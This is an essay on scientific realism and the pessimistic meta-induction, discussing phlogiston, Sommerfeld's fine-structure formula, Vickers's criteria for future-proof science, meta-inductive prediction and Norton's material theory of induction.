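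3. The new theory makes the same predictions, and makes them by way of some unobservable property of the metal.
4. Neither theory implies, from the hidden nature of a metal alone, which tests people will carry out on it.

The third condition is reasonable because we can't infer anything about acid from experience of rust alone, so a theory needs something to connect the two. If all four conditions hold, the new theory must contain a concept that applies to the same tested metals as "rich in phlogiston".

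The proof for two tests uses the third condition. By that condition, the new theory has a property P that links the positive results, so metals that rust have P, and metals with P dissolve. The theory also has a property Q that links the negative results in the same way.

- No metal can have both P and Q. In acid it would have to dissolve and also not dissolve, so the new theory would imply that nobody ever puts it in acid. The fourth condition rules this out.
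- No metal can lack both. In moist air it could neither rust nor fail to rust, so the theory would imply that nobody ever leaves it in moist air.
- Every metal therefore has exactly one of the two. Those with P rust and dissolve when tested, and the others do neither, which is just what the old theory said about metals rich in phlogiston.

In modern chemistry, P is electropositivity, the tendency to give up electrons. What the old chemists called the release of phlogiston corresponds to atoms donating electrons to the atoms they bond with, though the word "phlogiston" corresponds to nothing. According to Schurz, the old theory was right about the outer structure of phlogiston-richness, meaning its connections with what chemists observe, but wrong about its inner structure, since no special substance is involved.

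The second condition excludes many theories. Aristotle's physics gave each kind of motion a separate cause, so none of its concepts linked different tests. Schurz finds no correspondence between it and Newton's physics. The condition also excludes theories that explain each event by a separate wish of a god.

A concept can also have more than one counterpart in a later theory. Einstein's theory has two for Newton's "mass", the mass of a body at rest and a mass that increases with speed. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, they differ by five parts in a billion, so physicists using Newton's theory did not need to distinguish them.

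The theorem shows that if the new theory is true, the old one was partly true as well. This weakens Laudan's claim that the truth of modern theories would make the old ones wholly false. But the theorem does not establish that any theory is true, so it gives someone who doubts modern theories no reason to believe them. Doppelt (2012) raises a similar objection to other structural accounts of phlogiston in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, where he says they depend on assuming that current chemistry is true.

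Schurz therefore assumes what he calls minimal realism, which is the view that an approximately true theory of the world is possible in a language humans could use, even if nobody ever finds it or could understand it, and that this theory entails what we observe in the way the theorem requires. If this holds, today's successful concepts correspond to something in that ideal theory, just as phlogiston-richness corresponds to something in ours.

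This assumption is much weaker than assuming that present science is true, and it lets Schurz defend a form of realism without the no-miracles argument. But the conclusion is also weak, because the matching concept may be any property the ideal theory can express, however complicated. A chemist in 1770 could have used the same reasoning to conclude, correctly, that "rich in phlogiston" would correspond to something real, without learning anything about whether phlogiston existed.

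### The advantage of hindsight

Kyle Stanford, known for arguing that scientists overlook serious rivals to their theories, objects that selective realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success. For example, they use modern physics to make both judgements about Fresnel's claims. If both judgements come from the same source, their agreement is, in Stanford's words, "virtually guaranteed" and proves nothing.

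The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Psillos's reply that an old theory was successful whether or not anyone later replaced it, so historians can work out what produced the success without looking at the new theory. Only then should they ask what survived. Newton's theory accounted for 531 of the roughly 574 arcseconds by which Mercury's orbit turns each century. Before Einstein had a theory of his own, he knew that this success came from the law of attraction and the pull of the other planets. He then required the new theory to yield Newton's law as an approximation.

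This shows that people can sometimes identify the useful parts in advance, but not that they usually can. The ether is a strong counterexample. Maxwell understood the mathematics of light better than almost anyone, but he would have advised a selective realist to keep the ether from Fresnel's theory. Even a defence of selective realism, *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* (2022), accepts that only later research reveals that a false claim was inessential. It concludes that some of our present beliefs are completely true but that we do not know which ones.

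Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, looks for a test that physicists can apply while a theory is still in use. He would trust a term only if physicists can specify what it refers to within the range where the theory is accurate. The theory of fluids, for example, works only for volumes much larger than an atom. Pressure and density make sense at that scale, but the idea that a fluid is continuous however closely we look does not. Physicists can apply this test without knowing the next theory, as Stanford's objection requires. But it works best when they already know where their current theory stops being accurate, and for a new theory they may not.

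A claim's survival through changes of theory does not prove that it is true. Psillos agrees, but argues that the truth of the surviving claims best explains why successive theories converge on them. Hoyningen-Huene replies in *The Ultimate Argument Against Convergent Realism and Structural Realism* that the same stability could come from a theory that is extremely successful but seriously wrong about what exists.

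### The right formula from the wrong orbits

To test strategies like Psillos's, Lyons and Vickers listed rejected theories that had made striking new predictions. Few of Laudan's twelve examples had made such predictions. Vickers's *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* collects twenty cases, including Kepler's correct prediction that the Sun rotates. In another case, a belief in a vital force led to the nineteenth-century prediction that human embryos have gill slits.

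Realists can dismiss some of the twenty cases fairly easily. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky predicted that Venus would be hot because it had shot out of Jupiter as a comet and nearly collided with Earth a few thousand years ago. Venus is very hot, which most scientists had not expected. But the prediction was vague, and Vickers notes that any temperature above about 50 °C would have counted as a success.

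In another case, from the 1750s, lens makers built telescopes without coloured fringes by combining two kinds of glass. They took the idea from the eye, which they wrongly thought cancelled the fringes in a similar way. The brain removes them instead. Vickers argues that this false belief inspired the lens makers but was never part of their reasoning, since they designed the lenses using facts about glass and light.

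Sommerfeld's formula for the fine structure of hydrogen is much harder to explain away. In the model he started from, an electron in the second energy level has the same energy whether it moves in a circle or an ellipse. Sommerfeld took relativity into account, which changes the energy of an elliptical orbit slightly because the electron speeds up as it approaches the nucleus. He calculated that the level, at about 3.4 electronvolts, splits by about 0.000045 electronvolts, or one part in 75,000. Measurements matched his result. In 1928 physicists derived the same formula from Paul Dirac's new theory of the electron, which has no orbits.

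A realist can set caloric aside as idle but not the orbits, because the calculation was about how electrons move along them. Vickers considered this case a much greater threat than the related one of Niels Bohr's predictions for helium. In 2020 he proposed in response that the two derivations share enough relevant structure to explain their agreement.

That may be correct, but what survives is very abstract, so the answer suits structural realism better than Psillos's view. Physicists also needed Dirac's theory to see this structure, so nobody in 1916 could have picked it out as the part to believe, and a careful selective realist at the time would have believed in the orbits.

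### Who has to prove what?

Lyons also criticizes Psillos's definition of an essential claim. He argues that whether a claim contributed to a prediction doesn't depend on whether scientists could have used another claim instead. He thinks realists should stand by every claim that scientists actually used. That would make the pessimist's case easy to argue, because Laplace did use caloric.

In 2017 Vickers suggested a better definition. A claim does not deserve belief if it contributes to a theory's success only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. "Heat is a fluid that compressed air gives off" implies "compressed air warms up", and Laplace needed only the second.

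Vickers also divided the realist's task into answering the pessimist and saying what people should believe. For the first, he put the burden of proof on the pessimist, who has to reconstruct how scientists derived a prediction, identify the claims in that derivation that deserve belief, and show that at least one of them is not even close to the truth. The realist then only has to show that the false claim was inessential, without saying which claims were essential.

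This rule is fair for judging counterexamples, since it is the pessimist who offers them as refutations. But realists aim to say what we should believe about present theories, and a realist who only defends her view case by case has not done so.

The definition can also be hard to apply. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff predicted the pattern that light forms after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that light inside the hole behaves as if the screen were not there. Modern calculations from Maxwell's equations show that this assumption is badly wrong, yet his predictions are extremely accurate. Vickers had once presented this as a clear counterexample. He later noticed that the assumption contains far more information than is needed to derive the prediction, so a true part of it might be enough. In 2008 a physicist had already separated the "active" conditions in the hole from the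 inactive ones, but only by mathematically dividing Kirchhoff's assumption into components that may not correspond to anything physical.

Another difficulty is deciding where to stop weakening a claim. Vickers admits that if a prediction follows from a single claim, the weakest sufficient part of that claim is the prediction itself, so he applies the method only where several claims are needed together. Even then, a derivation may require only the mathematical structure, and the definition would lead back to structural realism. Mario Alai, who defends the definition, denies that this is always so. Dean Peters objects that the definition leaves out how a theory unifies many different results. Florian Boge and Dana Tulodziecki have added cases that they think the definition cannot handle, including the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease.

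Vickers (2019) concedes that the qualifications which help realists deal with the historical cases also expose them to more objections that have nothing to do with history.

### Claims that will last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers approaches the second project by looking at agreement among scientists instead of analysing derivations. He counts a claim as safe if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy.

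*Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* expresses doubt that anyone can identify exactly which claims will last. It argues that a successful prediction shows only that a hypothesis is at least partly true, and that scientists may later discard a partly true hypothesis.

Agreement among scientists is easier to check than which parts of a theory were essential to a derivation, and Vickers's criterion doesn't depend on knowing the next theory. But the case for the criterion is itself an induction from a short record of past agreements. Most physicists in 1890 would probably have stated without hedging that the ether exists. Vickers can answer that his criterion excludes them because their community was small and largely European. That requirement also excludes most of the history of science, so the claims that meet his criterion have had little more than a century to be proved wrong.

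Saatsi (2017), in *Replacing recipe realism*, thinks realists should stop looking for a general recipe of this kind. He proposes a more piecemeal realism, which he considers closer to scientists' attitude towards their best theories. His proposal fits the cases well, because the reasons for believing that light carries energy are specific to light and would be just as good without a rule that also covered phlogiston and the orbits of electrons.

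## Can a track record show that theories are true, or only that they predict well?

Selective realists still infer truth from success. Fresnel's formulas for reflected light worked, so these realists conclude that something in the light really oscillates at right angles to the ray. Schurz's argument about predictions doesn't make this inference, because a meta-inductivist never has to ask why a method succeeds.

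### What each argument scores

In a prediction game, each loss depends on two numbers, the prediction and the event. Anyone can check whether it rained, and the record stays the same even if meteorologists later change their theories about clouds. The pessimist counts a theory as a failure if today's scientists no longer believe in what it posits, so her scores can change even if nobody disputes the old measurements. Most chemists would have scored phlogiston theory as true in 1770 and as false in 1800.

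The optimality theorem does not extend to truth about unobservable things, because the game scores players only on their forecasts. Suppose two physicists compete to forecast how much light a pane of glass will reflect. Both use Fresnel's formulas, but one believes that light is a vibration of the ether and the other that it is an oscillating electric field. At most one of them is right about what light is. Since they make the same forecast every time, their losses are always equal, and a meta-inductivist who starts by weighting them equally will always do so.

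These forecasts can't help a Bayesian choose between the two hypotheses either. If she starts out thinking the electric field nine times as probable as the ether, she will still think so after a million measurements, because both hypotheses give every result the same probability. Adding more kinds of experiment may not help, since Maxwell's followers used his equations and still believed in the ether.

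The theorem also depends on averaging. If one forecaster says 0.9 and another says 0.2, their average, 0.55, is a valid prediction, but nobody can average two theories of light into a belief that it is 60% ether and 40% electric field. The meta-inductivist could say that the ether theory has a 60% chance of being true, but calculating her loss would require finding out whether the ether exists.

She could play a game about posits if the players forecast something people can check, such as whether physics textbooks in 2100 will still mention quarks. The regret bounds would apply to this game, but its winners would be good at forecasting what physicists will believe, which is not the same as knowing what exists.

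John Norton's *Small-r realism* (2026) uses life expectancy to show that an inference can be excellent without being certain. By American figures, a 20-year-old can expect to live for another 55.63 years, or 20,319 days. If she lives exactly that long and infers every morning that this day will not be her last, she will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. But she also finds out every day whether she was right, and physicists who believe in quarks have no comparable way to check their belief.

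### Relying on a theory without believing it

A person can therefore consistently follow the best-predicting theory and doubt its posits. A theory that implies tomorrow's eclipse cannot be more probable than the eclipse, but it can be much less probable. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, defines successful description in a way that explicitly allows a description to fit what people observe even if none of its claims about unobservable things is true.

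Shaw (2014), in *Evaluating and Explaining the Success of Science*, finds this attitude in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who suspended judgement about the true nature of things but accepted that food relieves hunger. Sextus also anticipated Stanford's argument about overlooked theories. He wrote that a school's theory was already sound before its founder was born, although nobody knew of it, so an undiscovered sound theory opposed to today's may exist now.

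Modern sceptics who share this attitude can still say that science makes progress. Laudan measured progress by how many problems a theory solves, as Vecsey (2024) explains in *Must Scientific Realists Respond to the Challenge of the PMI?* (PMI stands for pessimistic meta-induction). Scientists can check whether a theory solves a particular problem, but they have no agreed way of measuring how close it is to the truth.

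Even realists sometimes rely on a quantity without knowing what it is. When a kilogram of water boils away at 100 °C, it absorbs about 2,256.5 kilojoules of heat. Dividing this by the absolute temperature, 373.15 kelvin, shows that the water's entropy increases by about 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. *Small-r realism* describes this result as unchallengeable since the nineteenth century. Yet experts still dispute whether entropy is a physical quantity like energy, a measure of information, or just a tool for telling which way processes run.

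A realist can answer that trust in predictions depends on trust in the theory behind them. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in 1973 that experiments support a theory's laws about unobservable things, and support its further predictions because these follow from those laws. This seems most convincing for predictions of a new kind. Engineers trusted their calculations for a Moon landing before anyone had landed there. But they could make such calculations with Newton's law of gravity, and physicists had replaced Newton's force with curved spacetime half a century earlier. The realist has to add that Newton's theory was approximately true, which returns us to the dispute about how wrong an approximately true theory can be.

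Van Fraassen argues that scientific theories succeed because only those that predict well survive. In *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, Norton objects that a theory may be more likely to survive if it has also captured something deeper, and that van Fraassen has no argument that rules this out. Norton is right, but this possibility alone gives an anti-realist no reason to believe in any particular posit.

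Norton's own defence of realism relies on the evidence in each science. On 17 August 2017, detectors picked up gravitational waves for about 100 seconds. Over the following weeks, telescopes detected X-rays, ultraviolet, visible and infrared light, and radio waves from the same source. Astronomers concluded that two neutron stars had merged. One kind of instrument might have misled them, but it is hard to see why so many different kinds would agree if there had been no merger. Such agreement is a better reason for belief than a good forecasting record alone. However, the astronomers inferred a cause from observations, so Schurz's theorem cannot justify their conclusion.

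### Does the pessimistic argument undermine itself?

A pessimist who denies that caloric exists because modern physics has no place for it seems to trust the science she is attacking. The usual reply is that she is arguing by reductio and assumes the realist's premises only for the sake of argument. Similarly, an auditor can check a firm's accounts by the firm's own rules, and if the totals conflict, the firm has a problem whether or not she approves of the rules.

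The reply works, but it limits what the pessimist can conclude. She can argue that the realist's beliefs conflict, but she cannot use the same argument to claim that electrons probably do not exist. The realist can also choose which belief to give up, and selective realists give up the belief that the old theories were entirely wrong.

A second charge is that the pessimist uses induction to discredit induction. Norton thinks that if the pessimist convinces us that even the best science cannot rely on inductive inference, we should have no confidence in her own weaker inference. Vecsey reports a similar dilemma from the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff. If the pessimist argues that accepted theories are false, she casts doubt on the inductive method she is using, but if she attacks the method directly, she can no longer say that the theories are probably false.

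Vecsey's own version treats the pessimistic argument as one of the theories it condemns:

1. The pessimistic argument is a present-day theory about science, and it rests on empirical evidence.
2. It concludes that we should be pessimistic about present-day theories of science.
3. So we should be pessimistic about the pessimistic argument.

An obvious objection is that the pessimistic argument is about scientific theories but is not itself a scientific theory. Vecsey answers that its conclusion covers every present-day theory based on empirical evidence, including philosophical ones, and infers that realists may disregard the argument.

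But the historical record does not support such a broad conclusion. The theories on Laudan's list were wrong mainly about unobservable things such as caloric and the ether. The pessimist's own argument relies on claims about people and their writings, such as the claim that chemists gave up phlogiston. Historians can check such claims, and nobody has shown that they are usually false. The pessimist can therefore restrict her conclusion to claims about unobservable things, so that it does not apply to the historical claims she relies on.

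This restriction also helps her with a milder criticism that Vecsey quotes from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Bird says the argument's supporters should explain why reasoning about science succeeds where reasoning within science fails, though he does not think the argument refutes itself. Supporters can answer that predicting that scientists will abandon another posit extends a pattern historians have observed, while inferring that the ether exists goes from observations to a hidden cause. Vecsey notes that Laudan did not object to inductive generalisation but distrusted inference to the best explanation.

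The pessimist's safest prediction is that scientists will abandon today's posits. To conclude that those posits do not exist, she needs a further premise, such as Hesse's point that incompatible theories cannot all be true, plus a reason to think that ours are not the true ones.

Realists cannot disregard the argument, even if the pessimist has no right to use it. They trust induction themselves, and many of them accept that successful theories have often been wrong about what exists. They have to explain why the same should not be true of the theories they believe.

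### Optimistic inductions

Charles Richet drew on the same history in his 1895 reply to the Parisian pessimists. Researchers had isolated haemoglobin after experts had declared this all but impossible, and Richet inferred that similar declarations about other questions would also fail.

Richet thought that science could not reach the inner nature of things, so he was not projecting the truth of theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the successes he cited included the microscope, railways and the electric battery. A few cases are enough to show that experts can be wrong when they call a question hopeless, but to show that scientists will answer most questions, he would also have had to count the ones they had tried and failed to answer.

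Gyenis argues that physicists do not give up empirical success once they have it, and defines this success in three steps:

1. A theory allows many descriptions of how events might unfold, such as the orbits permitted by Newton's laws. Some of these fit what people observe in a given region of space and time, to the accuracy that the theory requires.
2. A theory tells two regions apart if some description fits one of them but not the other.
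3. Later physics keeps the success of earlier physics if it tells apart every pair of regions that earlier physics told apart.

In thermodynamics, two boxes of gas differ only if their pressure, temperature or volume differs. In statistical mechanics, which describes the motion of the molecules, they also differ if only their molecules move differently. Similarly, general relativity fits the motion of the planets over both ten years and a million years, while Newton's theory fits it over ten years but not over a million. The error in Newton's theory for Mercury is 43 arcseconds per century, which adds up to about 119 degrees over a million years.

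Gyenis argues that because later physics has always kept the success of earlier physics in this sense, future physics will keep the success of present physics. The premise and conclusion could both be true even if physicists replaced every posit, so the pessimistic induction could be right too. Both arguments generalise from the same past theories, but Gyenis's is about whether their success was kept, while the pessimistic induction is about whether their posits were.

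Critics might object that new theories sometimes lose successes of the old ones, which philosophers call Kuhn losses after the historian Thomas Kuhn. Gyenis replies that in the supposed examples, physicists lost an explanation but no predictions, or they never discarded the successful equation. N-rays are a different kind of case. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot believed he could detect this new radiation, but a visiting physicist showed that he could not detect it under ordinary precautions against bias. Physicists lost no successes when they dropped N-rays, because there had never been any.

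Gyenis does not defend the historical premise in detail, but it is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The physics of a given time includes every theory physicists accept at that time, so they can preserve an old success by keeping the old theory alongside the new one. Later physics also has to describe only some difference between a hot box and a cold one, which need not be the difference in temperature. Two boxes of gas practically never have their molecules in the same arrangement, so a theory that describes molecules meets this condition almost automatically.

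Realists who want to project truth usually argue from particular cases, such as the parts of caloric theory that survived. Shaw objects that a few such cases do not answer a general argument unless they generalise.

### What licenses an induction?

Norton thinks that counting cases is never enough to justify an induction. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all of them do, but an inference of the same form about wax would be a bad one. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. On Norton's *material theory of induction*, every good induction depends on a fact of this kind about its subject.

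Shech (2018), in *Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory*, looks for a fact that could justify the pessimistic induction and finds none. Park (2021), in a handout on the paper, sets out the candidates that Shech rejects. One is that all scientists use the scientific method, but this term covers very different methods. Another is scientists' personal traits, but these vary too much to justify the induction. A third is that something other than truth explains the success of all theories. Realists deny this, and the pessimist could establish it only by another induction of the same kind or by assuming what she wants to prove.

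Stanford's argument about overlooked theories has the same problem. He could appeal to the limits of the human mind, but Shech replies that these limits do not guarantee that there is a serious alternative to overlook. If we assume that there always is one, the argument no longer depends on history. Park finds this the weakest part of the paper and sees no reason why a claim about what is possible could not justify an induction.

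Frost-Arnold, in *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist*, offers another explanation of past failures: scientists had misleading evidence. Many of these failures may well have had this in common. But it justifies pessimism about present theories only if our evidence is misleading too, and realists think our evidence is much better than what past scientists had.

Norton applies the same standard to optimists. In Mizrahi's first samples, scientists had abandoned 15% of the theories and 12.5% of the laws. Norton doubts that anyone can infer from this that scientists have abandoned 15% of all theories, because that inference also needs a fact to license it. Random selection may license inferences about the reference works that Mizrahi sampled, but it cannot license inferences about theories those works leave out or about the future of the theories they include.

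Shech allows that a pessimistic induction can work within a narrow field. Many medical studies that were the first to investigate a question have proved unreliable, often because of shared flaws such as small samples or non-random assignment to treatments. We therefore have good reason to distrust a new study with the same flaws. The induction does not cover large randomised trials, because they lack these flaws.

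Some inductions about philosophy or science as a whole may also be justified. In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) argues from the cases he knows that thought experiments are always arguments in picturesque form. He justifies this induction by pointing out that there are few scientific thought experiments, that philosophers have studied them closely, and that critics have looked for a counterexample for thirty years without finding one. Pessimists have no similar justification for their induction about the thousands of theories that scientists have proposed.

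Gyenis does name a licensing fact. Physicists are very unlikely to discard a theory completely if doing so would lose empirical success, unless serious social upheaval disrupts their work. Shech's objection that scientists differ too much has less force here, because Gyenis relies on a single habit of physicists. The fact is plausible and directly supports the conclusion, since both concern what physicists will keep. Because the fact concerns only that, it cannot support any conclusion about what exists.

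The haemoglobin case is enough to support Richet's modest claim that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, because that claim needs only one example. To argue that scientists will probably answer some other question, he would need to know that it poses similar obstacles.

Schurz and Norton disagree about whether licensing facts can also answer Hume's problem of induction. In *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, Schurz and Thorn combine Norton's theory of ordinary induction with a universal justification for meta-induction. They think Norton's theory requires this addition because each licensing fact needs support from a more general one, until the reasoning becomes circular.

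Norton replies that the facts of science do not form such a hierarchy. They support one another in a tangle, and scientists can show the evidence for any well-established fact. Norton compares a person who still has doubts to a novice engineer who finds that every beam in a building is well supported but fears the building cannot stand. However, Hume's question applies to the whole building, because all the evidence that the beams will hold tomorrow comes from the past.

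Weighting by past success needs no fact about the world to license it, as long as the meta-inductivist claims only that she will do nearly as well in the long run as the best method in her pool. That guarantee, the regret bound, holds even in a world without regularities. But she needs a licensing fact if she expects the best method to keep predicting well. The patient with two doctors can lean towards the one who has been right eight times out of ten without knowing any medicine. But to expect that doctor to be right about eight of the next ten episodes, she has to know something about him or the illness, for example that she still has the same complaint.
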